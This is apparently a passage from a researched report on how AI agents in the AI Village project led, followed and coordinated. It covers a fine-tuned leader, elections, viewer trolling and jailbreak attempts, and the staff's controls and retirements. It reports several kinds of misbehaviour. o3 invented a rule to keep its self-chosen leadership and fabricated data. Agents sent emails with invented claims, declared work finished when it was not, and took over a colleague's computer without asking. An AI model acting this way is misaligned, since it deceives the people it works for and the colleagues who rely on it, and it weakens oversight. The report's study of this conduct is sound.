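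Claude Opus 4.5 led the repairs. The game's archive contained syntax errors, duplicate scenes and broken links, and the agents needed four rounds of fixes between Tuesday and Thursday. The first restored a missing scene but created new dead ends. The second removed the dead ends but broke the endings, and the third repaired them but left development files in the package. Opus 4.5 took each version through testing and rewrote six scenes from scratch when the backups turned out to be empty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote the test programs. Several agents reported that no broken links remained, but the next tester found more.

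The summary doesn't make clear whether Opus 4.5 was directing the testers or just doing most of the work, but agents seem to have followed Opus 4.5 rather than DeepSeek in the order they tested the fixes. DeepSeek's main recorded contribution after choosing the game was to declare it "DEPLOYED AND SIGNED-OFF" on Thursday, about half an hour before the deadline.

On Friday the leader, DeepSeek, became the bottleneck. The agents had merged 40 entries into the knowledge base, but the finished archive was on DeepSeek's computer. The others could not connect to that machine, and DeepSeek, which works only with text, could not use Google Drive. It tried to paste the file into the chat as encoded text in twelve pieces, but the chat cut off the first. Several agents had prepared to decode the pieces and could only wait.

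Winning two elections did not lead DeepSeek to direct others often. The chart that shows it with an even balance probably covers this week. Its reputation for bossiness dates from later months, when it held no office.

### How the agents trained a leader

On 26 May the staff gave four agents in #best the job of fine-tuning a model that would lead their room during the next goal, deciding what they worked on and how. The four were Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of examples. The agents used LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of added weights. In the opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), the staff urged the agents to keep revising until they were happy and required a unanimous vote to keep a leader.

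Tekofsky (2026), in *AIs finetune their own leader*, recounts that GPT-5.5 first described the leader as a manager who hands out work for the team, with no vision of its own. Opus 4.7 agreed and took over the planning. It asked the group three questions, about the leader's skills, personality and training data. While the others were still getting oriented, it wrote ten sample situations with the response it wanted in each. In one, the leader was to be kind to an agent that had not replied for four hours, and in another, it was to avoid forcing consensus.

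Opus 4.7 then nearly forced a consensus itself. It proposed starting from a very small model, such as Qwen3-8B, while Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a somewhat larger one. GPT-5.5 had gone silent. Opus 4.7 assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed, ignored Gemini's suggestion, and told Kimi that the group was close to consensus if Kimi was happy with the plan, which it was. A year earlier, o3 had also treated a silent colleague as a supporter, though Opus 4.7 gained only a faster start by doing so. Nobody had put Opus 4.7 in charge, but the others worked from its plan, so the Village's most deliberate experiment with formal leadership had a self-appointed coordinator.

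The training went through several stages.

1. The agents added 25 examples to the first ten. They took these from the chat of 11 to 15 May, a week that Kimi had picked out for its good leadership. Tekofsky notes that even simple behaviors usually need hundreds or thousands of examples. None of the agents' data sets exceeded 89.
2. The first small models failed in basic ways. One gave empty answers. Another, once deployed, spent its short life reasoning about which button to click and never found the tool for posting in the chat. Opus 4.7 concluded that they had trained it on short coordination messages, while a real Village prompt contains long instructions, tool descriptions and a log of events.
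3. The agents voted unanimously, if reluctantly, for version 10. GPT-5.5 insisted that their email to the staff mention a known flaw. On 28 May this version typed out the markup of a tool call as ordinary text when it should have called the tool, and saved the same markup to its memory.
4. Binksmith told the agents to stop training tiny models and use Kimi K2.6, which already knew how to work in the Village.
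5. The agents prompted Kimi to answer as the leader they wanted, then trained a copy of Kimi on those answers so that it would behave that way without the prompt. Tekofsky counts 22 distinct examples.
6. Claude Opus 4.8 joined the Village that day. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes how it found a gap in the work and claimed it within three minutes. It built a testing program and discovered that the models had been inventing placeholders because the test prompt never stated their current goal. Adding one line with the goal raised one version's score from 0.793 to 0.927, with no further training.
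7. After three test runs scored above 0.90, the agents voted unanimously to keep the model.

The new leader got stuck immediately. It had opened the Village website, which streams the agents' screens, so it saw its own thoughts in every screenshot. Tekofsky doubts that the fine-tuning caused this, because the ordinary Kimi had shown milder signs of the same confusion on the first day of the goal. Once the leader closed the page, it proposed that the agents build a software toolkit for working together and assigned each module an owner. The agents finished the toolkit that day.

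### Why AI Digest called it a barking simpleton

Tekofsky's account, which AI Village published on 8 July, calls the leader "A barking simpleton" in its title. Tekofsky does not explain the nickname, but "simpleton" fits the agents' choices. They were told to settle for nothing less than a leader they liked, but they wanted a delegation tool and chose the smallest model that might work. They focused on speed and price, which the staff had not mentioned. Tekofsky wonders whether fine-tuning achieved more than putting the same 22 examples in the prompt would have. The fine-tuned model was at least cheaper to run, and fine-tuning avoided the risk that other text in the prompt would contradict the examples.

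The leader's harsh tone is harder to trace to the agents. They had wanted a leader that was "concise, calm, evidence-seeking, and consensus-building but willing to make reversible decisions". The leader they got sent orders in capital letters and told them there would be no relief. Tekofsky attributes the capitals to the 22 examples. The staff's opening message for the following week may also have contributed. It told the leader to keep everybody taking actions and to prevent any switch "to monitoring or waiting", and the leader's most repeated order was a more forceful version of that instruction.

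Tekofsky also asked separate instances of three of the models, with no history in the Village, what makes a good leader. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended "Empowerment over Micromanagement", GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanaging, and Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness. The Village's agents had been running for dozens of hours before they designed their leader, so their history may have given them simpler preferences. Tekofsky says one run cannot settle this. The tasks also differed, because describing an ideal leader takes one reply, while building one takes days of failed training runs, and cutting the specification is an easy way to finish.

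### A week of orders

The leader took charge of #best on Monday 1 June. In the opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026), the staff asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.8 and Kimi to follow its instructions. They could replace it by a unanimous vote of everyone except the leader and go back to fine-tuning. The staff also moved Opus 4.7, the room's busiest organizer, to #rest, so it is unclear how the two would have got on.

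The staff first deployed the leader with the wrong model and had to correct this. Within minutes, the leader announced its project, Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, such as how many messages each agent sent and who talked to whom. At 17:04 it assigned each agent a module to write, and at 17:21 it reported that the whole program was running on live data.

For the rest of the week it gave out work in rounds, usually three to six a day, with a named owner and acceptance criteria for every task. Most rounds included the demand "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." By Friday evening the agents had merged 60 proposed code changes, and their 392 tests covered every line and branch of the program.

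Besides delegating, the leader ran its own checks and caught a bug that scrambled the order of the reports, according to AI Digest's machine-generated profile. But in the message quoted as evidence, the leader thanks Kimi, a follower, for an "Excellent catch" and promises a fix, so Kimi had found the bug.

The dashboard worked, and Tekofsky judged its figures roughly correct. But nobody had programmed it to exclude humans, so it listed Binksmith as a highly competitive AI model. Complete test coverage could not reveal this mistake because the code worked as intended. The agents had become very good at meeting the leader's criteria, but nobody seems to have asked what the dashboard was for.

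None of the followers called for a vote to replace the leader. Tekofsky attributes this to the leader driving them too fast to reflect on how well it led, and to their own preference for consensus. The rules also made removal difficult. Any of the four could block it, one of them was the model from which the leader had been copied, and a successful vote would have sent them all back to the training they had just escaped. They may also have been content with the leader, which Gemini 3.5 Flash praised until the end.

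### Followers who waited for orders

Gemini 3.5 Flash depended on the leader more than any other agent did. After finishing a task, it would spend several turns searching the chat history for a new assignment instead of looking for something useful to do. The automated program that prods idle agents had to nudge it on nearly every day of the week. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that it followed through on 95% of the 175 requests it received from other agents, a higher rate than GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7.

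Gemini 3.5 Flash had some reason to search, since an agent that regularly compresses its memory can easily miss an instruction when its leader issues several rounds of tasks a day. But it kept searching after the leader had forbidden it outright. Opus 4.8 likewise kept pausing after the leader had told everyone not to. These lapses barely affect the leader's 99% follow-through rate, which suggests that AI Digest's count covers particular tasks and mostly misses standing rules.

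The leader's absences were a small test of how much the team needed it. On Wednesday it went offline while the staff fixed a bug, and the others kept working. On Friday it ran out of credits, the paid allowance for running its model, at about 11:33 and returned an hour later. In that hour the other agents merged eight changes, numbers 51 to 58. The first 50 had taken more than 17 working hours, or about three an hour, and the team merged only two more after the leader came back.

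That doesn't mean the leader was slowing them down. The changes merged during the outage probably included work from the leader's last round, and the leader spent the afternoon on final checks, which produce few changes. But the agents clearly could work without new orders. They continued the kind of work they already had, reviewing one another's code and doing more testing. AI Digest does not mention anyone proposing a new direction or taking over the assignments.

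### The room without a leader

The agents in #rest had no formal leader in either week. On 26 May the staff told them to choose their own goals, and most wrote poems and essays or built small games. Eight of them then wrote a 10,362-word paper together on the idea that a record of an experience cannot be both easy to read and fully alive. AI Digest names no organizer for the paper. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied much of the theory, and GPT-5.2 checked that the published page was online.

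DeepSeek also tried to organize the other agents in those days. It designed a system for tracking how well the agents preserved their projects and coordinated its rollout across the Village. Its command line was failing, so other agents had to carry out every step. Periods like this may account for some of its high score for directing others.

During the leader's week, several agents in #rest spent hours on theories about why two days were missing from the Village's records, until Opus 4.7 pointed out that the days were a Saturday and a Sunday, when the Village does not run. A leader might have ended the search sooner or assigned more agents to it. The rooms are a poor comparison because they contained different models and the staff had asked only one room to build something together.

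### A different client every day

The staff retired the leader on 8 June. The four remaining agents in #best then had to plan an event in San Francisco with help from Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the 2025 event (AI Digest, *Organize an event!*, 2026). At the end of the month, the staff tried a looser kind of authority in the assistant contest. Each day, one agent invented a human character with a job and problems, and the others competed to help.

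| Day | Client played by | Character's project |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A grant in marine biology |
| 30 June | GPT-5.5 | A food-rescue charity |
| 1 July | Claude Opus 4.8 | The launch of an independent video game |
| 2 July | Claude Fable 5 | The program for a letterpress festival |
| 3 July | Claude Sonnet 5 | A bookstore's tenth anniversary |

The staff had given Thursday to Kimi and reserved Friday for a review. Two unscheduled Claude models played the client on those days instead, and AI Digest does not explain who changed the schedule.

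The assistants did what the client asked, but they also argued, which the leader's team had rarely done. On Thursday the client, a printer with a budget of $9,500, demanded 5,000 copies of a booklet. The assistants went through the costs with her and talked her down to 1,200 copies plus a free digital version, even with $1,000 from her reserve. They could check her order against her stated budget, while the leader's demand to keep shipping came with no such limit.

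In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problem had been waiting for instructions, but now it invented details the client had not given it. On Thursday it made up an email address, a street address, two planning dates and the price of some paper. On Friday it invented staff members for the bookstore and put a page online with the wrong raffle prize. The client complained that "this is the THIRD time today you've published something live without asking me first".

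The kind of work probably explains much of the change. The leader had assigned pieces of code with explicit criteria, and tests could catch many errors. Work for an imaginary client left many facts unstated, and an agent could publish a web page without anyone else's approval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did its work in both weeks, so a count of completed requests would miss most of the difference.

The agents unanimously named Opus 4.8 the best assistant, largely for its reliability. The client's authority ended with the day, but the role may have affected scores in AI Digest's charts. Sonnet 5 was not among the four agents in #best when the contest began, and the room's chart seems to end in early July, so its score of +0.1 covers only a few days, including one when its job was to give orders. Fable 5's +0.2 may have a similar explanation.

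### Waiting for a ruling in November

The agents' census of AI agents, which began on 11 November, also had named leaders. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* includes a memory file from 13 November that lists two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as tiebreaker. A week later, GPT-5.1's memory file, on its profile at AI Digest, listed Fable 5.2 as the only lead and Astra as not a co-lead, citing a numbered entry in the project's issue tracker. Either the arrangement changed or one of the agents was mistaken.

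This makes it less likely that Astra was acting on its own authority when it ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop merging code, at least in the first days. It is unclear how the leaders got their positions, since neither file records a vote or a staff decision.

Under these leaders, agents generally waited to be given work. Opus 4.5 noted an instruction from Astra to "Wait quietly for direct assignment". GPT-5.1 resolved to act only when a message named it and gave it a concrete task, and its five latest computer sessions, from 20 November, all consisted of waiting for such a message. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* shows the leader's former base model waiting for an assignment from Fable 5.2 and filing records under "Ruling 234". If the rulings were numbered from the start of the census, there were about 29 per working day.

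Agents waited for requests because those that acted without one had caused trouble. Opus 4.5, for example, sent in revisions when it was only supposed to read, and it later apologized. A single lead could also review only a limited amount of work. The June leader had pushed its team to produce more, while the census leaders had to hold back agents that produced too much.

Leaders could not always get other agents to do as they asked. DeepSeek, which the other agents had twice elected leader, was now among the least responsive to its own leaders. Astra and Fable 5.2 asked it to stop posting status updates, and it posted eight more after the second request, according to its AI Digest profile.

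### Uptake with and without a formal leader

AI Digest's figures allow a rough comparison between the fine-tuned leader and agents that directed others without a title.

| Agent | Role | Requests made | Others agreed | Others followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Tuned Leader | Formal leader, June | 111 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Organized the training of the leader | 95 | 99% | 88% |
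| Claude Opus 4.5 | Steered the repairs in January | 306 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | Ruled on the length of the leader's term | 191 | 96% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Follower, and the model the leader was trained from | 82 | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Follower | 53 | 86% | 77% |

About one of the leader's 111 requests went undone, compared with roughly one in ten for the unofficial organizers. The gain is modest because the agents of 2026 do most of what anyone asks. The larger difference is that the leader made about four requests an hour, eleven times o3's rate. Its balance was +3.7, while the highest in the summer 2025 chart in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* was +0.4.

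Kimi is the closest thing to a control. The leader was a copy of Kimi fine-tuned on 22 examples, and the two worked in the same room with several of the same colleagues. Others carried out 80% of Kimi's requests and 99% of the leader's. Because the two models differed by so little training, most of the gap is probably due to the leader's position and the instruction telling staff to follow it. But the leader also gave unusually clear orders, and coding tasks with tests are easier to finish than many of the things Kimi asked for during other goals.

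The leader was much better at giving direction than at taking it, and carried out only about four of the twelve requests that others made of it. Its followers also stopped organizing one another. In the chart on its profile, AI Digest gives all four followers a negative balance, from −0.6 for GPT-5.5 to −1.1 for Kimi. Opus 4.7 is the only other agent with a positive score, at +0.8. It had left the room by then, so its score presumably comes from the days when it was organizing the training.

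In January, by contrast, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 had kept organizing under an elected leader, DeepSeek. DeepSeek could choose the goal, but the posted goal did not tell the other agents to follow DeepSeek's orders, and the group was about twice as large. AI Digest has no separate follow-through figures for that week. The staff also did not keep the trained leader while removing the instruction to obey it. Doing so would have shown whether the agents followed it because they accepted it as their leader or because the prompt told them to.

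## How viewers, staff and outside observers responded

Viewers, staff and outside commentators all reacted to agents that tried to take charge, but only viewers and staff could affect what the agents did next. Viewers lost most of their influence when the staff closed the chat in the summer of 2025. The staff kept theirs and used it to quiet, correct or remove agents, including o3, that disrupted the others. Commentators mainly affected the coordinators' reputations by describing them as bosses, comic characters or malfunctioning programs.

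### Viewers in the chat

During the fundraiser, many viewers asked the agents to do other things. Tekofsky reports that viewers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make Arkanoid games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to tutor math in Spanish. Others wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw or encouraged the agents to try an OnlyFans page. The staff introduced chat moderation earlier than planned, apparently because of requests like these.

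Such requests from viewers made it hard for any agent to organize the others. Tekofsky compares the agents to an overexcited coworker who dives into whatever is in front of them. Viewers' messages appeared in the same chat as the agents' own, so an agent that handed out tasks had to compete with viewers for the others' attention.

The chat had no marker for staff either. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents had remembered that he and his colleague Zak were often the people who could fix things. Claude Opus 4 also kept a running log in its memory of which humans were helpful and which it should not trust, because some visitors were trying to distract the agents or jailbreak them (talk them out of their safeguards). The agents rarely dismissed anyone openly, so a viewer listed as untrustworthy would probably not have known. Each agent had its own memory file, so they could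 disagree about which humans to listen to.

Viewers do not seem to have regarded any one agent as the boss. They took requests to whichever agent they liked, and Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the park event, volunteered by writing to Sonnet although o3 was handling the venue. When o3 began giving a lot of orders, viewers suggested an election. One viewer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade. It declined and promised to do better, but the staff replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23.

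Viewers helped most by correcting the agents' factual mistakes. During the fundraiser, Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to a donor, made up the address, and kept trying to work out why the email would not send until a human explained that the address did not exist. In the merchandise contest, Opus spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken. According to AI Digest's machine summary of the contest, a chat user called paleink then pointed out that the store's name was too long. Viewers also solved CAPTCHAs for the Claude agents.

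Binksmith recalls a viewer suggesting that venues were ignoring the agents' emails because they were signed by "Claude 3.7 Sonnet". The agents then adopted human names, and o3 became Olivia Zhao. The other agents started calling it Olivia even among themselves.

Viewers who trolled the merchandise contest easily persuaded agents with confident claims. On 27 June 2025, the second day, viewers with names such as BearSquirrel, POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel announced that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidized Japanese bears by 35%, and that goldfish had risen 9,872%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls abandoning a design of a neural network blooming like a flower because it saw "clear market demand" for bears. Sonnet designed a shirt for an "AI Village Squirrel Squad". The trolls had no authority over the agents, but they changed two agents' plans within about an hour,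 faster than most of o3's orders had.

Another viewer suggested that Opus play a villain, and for days Opus posted messages about its "dark overlord" empire until Binksmith asked it to stop. A reader who later came across the messages asked the staff what had led to them, since the other agents all talked like office workers, and the staff explained that a visitor had suggested the role. Any agent that took charge before July 2025 may also have been acting on a viewer's suggestion, so it is easy to mistake such behavior for spontaneous.

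In June 2025, during the holiday week when the agents agreed on a rotating leadership, one viewer tried to organize the whole team around an esoteric productivity framework. According to AI Digest's machine summary of that week, the agents narrowly avoided getting "jailbroken". The word normally refers to bypassing a model's safeguards, but this viewer seems to have wanted to change how the agents worked. The framework got furthest through o3, which falsely claimed that the team was already using it. That claim did not hold up when viewers questioned it. If one of the more reliable agents had vouched for the framework, the others might well have adopted it.

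### Closing the chat

The staff closed the chat partway through the merchandise contest. In their notes on Gemini's account, they say they wanted to see what strategies the agents would adopt without human advice, and how well they would carry them out. Binksmith adds that the first agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed human guidance. The newer ones could act independently, and he wanted to be confident that their strategies were their own. He recalls that viewers occasionally trolled the agents, but neither explanation gives trolling as the reason for closing the chat.

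The note appears just after the trolling of 27 June, but the staff probably closed the chat a few days later. A viewer was still helping Opus on 30 June. According to the same notes, Opus began the villain act a viewer had proposed only after Gemini's store opened, about 2 July, 13 days before the contest ended.

Closing the chat made it much clearer who was responsible for what. Tekofsky points out that the agents sent spam and made false claims about partnerships with charities without any human prompting. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered the email campaign in October 2025, no viewer could have suggested it in the chat. Binksmith acknowledges that outsiders can still have some influence, since the agents browse the internet and people sometimes email them, but he notes that recent agents often don't read or act on their email.

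Closing the chat also cut the agents off from the viewers who had been correcting them. Viewers had said repeatedly that o3's list of 93 guests did not exist, and they had pressed o3 about the productivity framework. When the agents built up a catalog of supposed bugs in August and September, only the staff and the agents themselves were left to question it. Viewers might not have changed this, since the agents had ignored them about the guest list for days. The group was also larger by then, so closing the chat was at most one of several causes.

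Viewers could still help, but usually only when an agent asked. Staff gave the agents a way to request a human for jobs that only a person could do. Some requests were odd. During a chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro decided that a tired human was pressing its buttons for it, so it requested a human and asked them to make themselves a coffee. Kozobarich and Horwitz say that friendly emails and comments on the agents' blogs were rare, and distinguish them from repeatedly telling an agent what to do.

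Gemini 3 Pro also used the request tool to check what staff told it. After Binksmith told the agents that Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked a volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the volunteer could not, it recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through rigorous testing. This preserved the correction but left out Binksmith, and crediting him might have made Gemini more willing to believe him the next time.

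### How the staff limited who could lead

A message from the staff could redirect the whole Village. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls giving an instruction while the agents were all busy with something else. All ten thanked her for a great idea and changed direction immediately. No self-appointed coordinator had comparable influence. Tekofsky sees the same readiness to agree in the election of January 2026, when some agents reasoned that it made sense to vote for DeepSeek-V3.2 because it already had the most votes.

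In the first season, the agents organized one another mainly through Google Docs, progress trackers and reports, and they spent so much time writing these that the staff had to urge them to do something else. According to Tekofsky, this did not make them much more effective, because viewers still distracted them easily and they often did not know what to do instead.

The staff told GPT-4.1 to go to sleep, although they had replaced its predecessor, GPT-4o, for pausing itself for days. Tekofsky explains that GPT-4.1 was "so actively unhelpful to other agents" that the staff wanted it inactive. It had been filing incorrect reports on other agents' work, so the pause also ended its attempt to monitor them. The measure was mild, since GPT-4.1 stayed in the Village and later wrote the story for the park event.

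Staff instructions failed when several agents had recorded a different version of events in their memory files. The goal for the first week of September 2025 gave the agents formal roles as two debating teams and a judge. AI Digest's timeline reports that they struggled with the timing rules and forfeited speeches, then dropped the debates for their bug catalog despite Binksmith's reminders. Kozobarich and Horwitz write that at other times agents accused the staff of gaslighting them or of the "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". The agents once convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them in two months. In the sabotage game of March 2026, they kept a vote against a colleague after the staff had confirmed the colleague's defense.

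On the last day of the chess tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the helpdesk about "game-breaking bugs", and the staff told it to do its best with workarounds. In response, it called their behavior "deeply disappointing", quit the tournament, and then appointed itself the tournament's historian. It compared itself to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

A talk with Gemini in July 2025 helped keep it active in the Village, where it went on to lead the bug hunt and, in October, to name itself team coordinator. On 9 July Gemini published an article describing itself as a trapped AI and pleading for help. It had already emailed the helpdesk but ignored the reply. The next day Zak concluded that Gemini was misclicking because it was misusing the tool that gives a button's position on the screen, and the staff restarted its computer. Tekofsky calls this possibly the first mental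 health intervention for an AI.

In June 2026 the staff left the other agents to deal with Gemini 2.5 Pro's imagined adversary, and several took charge. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro began taking over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking, while Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the agents were ganging up on their colleague and proposed that they wait. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to work with the agents it considered the most "hesitant". Nine minutes after the intervention began, it accepted that its computer was fine.

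The correction was still in Gemini's memory file a week later, so the agents had succeeded where Binksmith's reminders in September 2025 had failed. It may have helped that Gemini ran the tests itself and that most of the other agents told it the same thing at once. But Gemini was no better at the Village's goals when it returned to them, and it went back to blaming bugs instead of an enemy.

The staff's rules on contacting people outside the Village have probably limited would-be leaders more than any single message has. In the September 2025 experiment, the staff stepped in to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. That autumn, Tekofsky reports, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their benefits tool and their game, most of which contained invented claims. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made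 up many of the addresses. In December, some people considered the agents' unsolicited thank-you emails spam. In response, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and later introduced a tool for requesting approval. An agent must submit the recipient and the text, and the staff approve only messages they expect to be of substantial value to the recipient.

An agent can still persuade its colleagues to start an email campaign, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in October 2025. But the staff now decide whether the emails go out, unless the recipients wrote first or are other AIs. A self-appointed coordinator therefore has much less power over the outside world than over the group.

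### The removal of o3

The staff took their strongest measure against o3, the most persistent organizer of 2025, by retiring it. Tekofsky explains that they retire agents that cannot use the tools or that "unduly derail other agents", and that they removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. AI Digest's timeline, which runs to about mid-November 2025, does not list o3 as leaving. Tekofsky's account appeared on 2 February 2026, according to the AI Village archive, so the staff must have retired o3 between those dates.

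The staff did not remove o3 for being bossy. By that autumn it was giving only slightly more orders than it took, and they had not acted against it in June, when it was running the Village on the authority of a rule it had invented. Its colleagues still believed it, as they had believed its guest list.

Tekofsky described an experiment to Thing of Things that suggests why correcting o3 did not work. In a side Village, she asked models with no memories to start a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or were blocked by CAPTCHAs, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 said that it could not create an account, then supplied a made-up username and password. From the records, she concluded that o3 generated placeholder data, forgot doing so, and then came to believe the data was real. Because o3 made up the login details without any history in the Village, clearing its memory would probably not have stopped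 this behavior.

DeepSeek-V3.2 has fared better, although the staff's blog ranks it as the agent that most often dupes others. In mid-2026 Binksmith wrote that the staff had not needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months. DeepSeek usually works in #rest, so it cannot easily mislead the strongest models, whereas in 2025 o3 shared one room with everyone. Newer agents are also more likely to refuse other agents' requests. Both changes make it easier for the staff to leave a disruptive agent in place.

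### Leaders, managers and toddlers

Tekofsky told Thing of Things that o3 seemed to perform "Baby's First Power-Seeking". In AI safety, power-seeking means acquiring influence or resources beyond what a task requires. She immediately added that o3 can come across as manipulative, but that she was not claiming it was doing anything manipulative. For example, when o3 failed to set up a store in the merchandise contest, it began helping its competitors. Its help was so useless that it would have worked well as sabotage, but Tekofsky thinks it was probably trying to help.

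After hearing about the vote on the operations lead, Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that one could not help seeing parallels between o3 and "the company leadership that created these models", without naming anyone. He said this partly as a joke, and offered no evidence that a developer's management style affects its models. More seriously, he said that a self-serving false rule is bad whether or not the agent intended it. Binksmith agreed, and said the episode had made him less keen to use o3 for his own work.

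Kozobarich and Horwitz call Gemini 2.5 Pro a "martyred middle manager", which is funny and fits its tone. But the phrase also implies a hierarchy, and there was none in October 2025. A reader may therefore see Gemini's orders as an abuse of authority, when it had no authority unless a colleague chose to obey. "Leader" is also misleading, since it suggests that the others followed. o3 chose the title of operations lead and Gemini chose team coordinator, so anyone who repeats these titles is partly relying on the agents' own descriptions.

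The two observers also cite Gemini's reasoning, including the remark "elementary stuff really", as evidence of its sense of superiority. But they suspect that a smaller model writes the public summaries of that reasoning. In one case, the summary called two rivals "smug bastards" while Gemini congratulated them in the chat. If the observers are right, some of the arrogance may come from the summarizer. The orders that Gemini posted in the chat are much better evidence, because its colleagues could read them and respond.

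Other people mostly find the agents funny. A participant in one of Tekofsky's user panels on the website said it was "like watching toddlers with English degrees". Binksmith finds people most often mention how cute the agents are, which he attributes to their earnestness. A commenter on a staff post compared them to very bright children in their parents' lab coats, but also thought the Village might be the best place to watch agents in near-natural conditions. The press feature *Bot on earth?* has a pun for a title and includes the agents' useless spreadsheets. Someone who sees the agents this way is likely to find o3's title as operations lead charming, and may overlook how much time its colleagues lost.

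Kozobarich and Horwitz also enjoy the comedy, but they treat the behavior as a malfunction that can spread. They argue that a model's strange beliefs disappear when an ordinary chat ends, but in the Village compliant agents defer to confident ones, so one agent's distorted view can become the group's. They are not affiliated with the project and describe their notes as the extended observations of two enthusiasts, far from a scientific document. Their argument explains better than the word "manager" why other agents followed Gemini, since those agents mainly accepted its account of what was broken.

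The staff warn against generalizing from any of these stories. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", meaning it shows that a behavior can happen, but another run might turn out entirely differently. By that standard, o3's conduct shows that a frontier model can name itself leader and invent a rule to keep the job, but not how often models do this or that o3 would do it again. The staff made a stronger kind of claim when they ranked models by bossiness on their blog in August 2026, and that claim needs the counts of requests as well as anecdotes.

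The anecdotes are also a skewed sample. Binksmith acknowledges that the staff miss a great deal and can publish only a fraction of what happens, and he has said that viewers on the project's Discord server help them find the funny moments. An agent that gives orders in military language is much more likely to be noticed this way than one that quietly asks another agent to test a file. Over a longer stay, Claude Opus 4.5 has made more requests of other agents than o3 did, yet none of these commentators calls it a leader or a manager.

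## Comparisons with a control and the value of a coordinator

AI Digest's records can show that an agent gave orders and that others followed them. Whether the orders were worth giving depends on how the same goal would have gone without them, and the staff have seldom tested that. Tekofsky mentions two kinds of comparison from 2025: single agents working on a Village goal, and a contest repeated without the group chat. She gives no scores or number of runs for the contest. Researchers outside the Village have run much better controlled experiments, but their agents had neither months of memory nor colleagues from several developers.

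### One agent against the whole group

The staff ran "a few experiments" in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone. Tekofsky writes that the single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. She does not name the goals or the models, or say how the staff judged effectiveness.

If one agent can match a group of seven, most of the group's extra labor is wasted. Some goals, such as the 2025 fundraiser, are hard to divide among agents, and agents also repeat one another's work. Tekofsky stresses that they mislead one another as well, and suspects that the strongest agents might do better alone. A good coordinator could in principle recover some of the loss, and the 2025 coordinators evidently did not recover much. But the single-agent runs removed the coordinator along with everyone else, so they do not show whether a group with o3 did better or worse than the same group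 would have done without it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a controlled experiment. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied only how the agents coordinated and how capable the model was. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The fixed budget matters when applying this result to the Village, where ten agents use roughly ten times the computation of one, so they would be less efficient if they only matched a single agent's results.

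A lone agent does well partly because it can see everything it has already done. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) reports that, with matched prompts, single agents produced more varied ideas than several agents working in parallel, which often converged on the same ones. A coordinator would give parallel agents some of the information they lack by telling each one what the others have tried, but the Village's shared chat already provides part of it.

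### The games goal without a chat

The staff repeated the goal of 18 to 22 August 2025, when seven agents had a week to complete as many games as they could. According to Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, they completed none in the original run. The machine-generated summary in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) instead credits Claude Opus 4.1 with two, Mahjongg Solitaire and 2048. Binksmith's count is more believable. Opus 4.1 never matched a pair of tiles in Mahjongg Solitaire, and the same summary gives its best tile in 2048 as 256, when completing the game requires a tile worth 2,048.

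The shared chat affected which games the agents played. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper, then followed Claude Opus 4 to 2048 and outscored it, 3,076 points to 3,036. Tekofsky reports that agents announced which games were going well, and that others copied them and scored higher totals than they would have alone. When the staff reran the goal without a shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they had started.

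This supports the value of shared information but gives hardly any evidence for the value of organizing. Nobody assigned games, and GPT-5 started a scoresheet for the contest but entered little useful data. The information also did not reach every agent, because GPT-5 chose Minesweeper about a minute into the original run and played it all week without coming close to a win.

Copying also drew agents toward one game, though the best choice for such slow players was probably an idle game, in which currency builds up while the player waits. Gemini 2.5 Pro found one after trying more than 19 games, mainly because it kept deciding that the others were broken. A coordinator might have spread the agents over many games and then moved them all to the best one. But the contest had a single winner, so no agent had a reason to propose this.

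The Village came close to a parallel comparison after the 2026 sabotage game. The staff split the agents into two rooms, and each developed its own copy of the same role-playing game. According to AI Digest, one agent per room was to serve as Lead Designer for the first three days, directing the work and spending most of its time playing the game. Since both rooms had a leader and the rooms contained different models, a difference between the two games could not be attributed to leadership. Leaving one room without a Lead Designer, then swapping which room had one, would have come closer to a controlled comparison.

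### An elected leader in a simulated fishery

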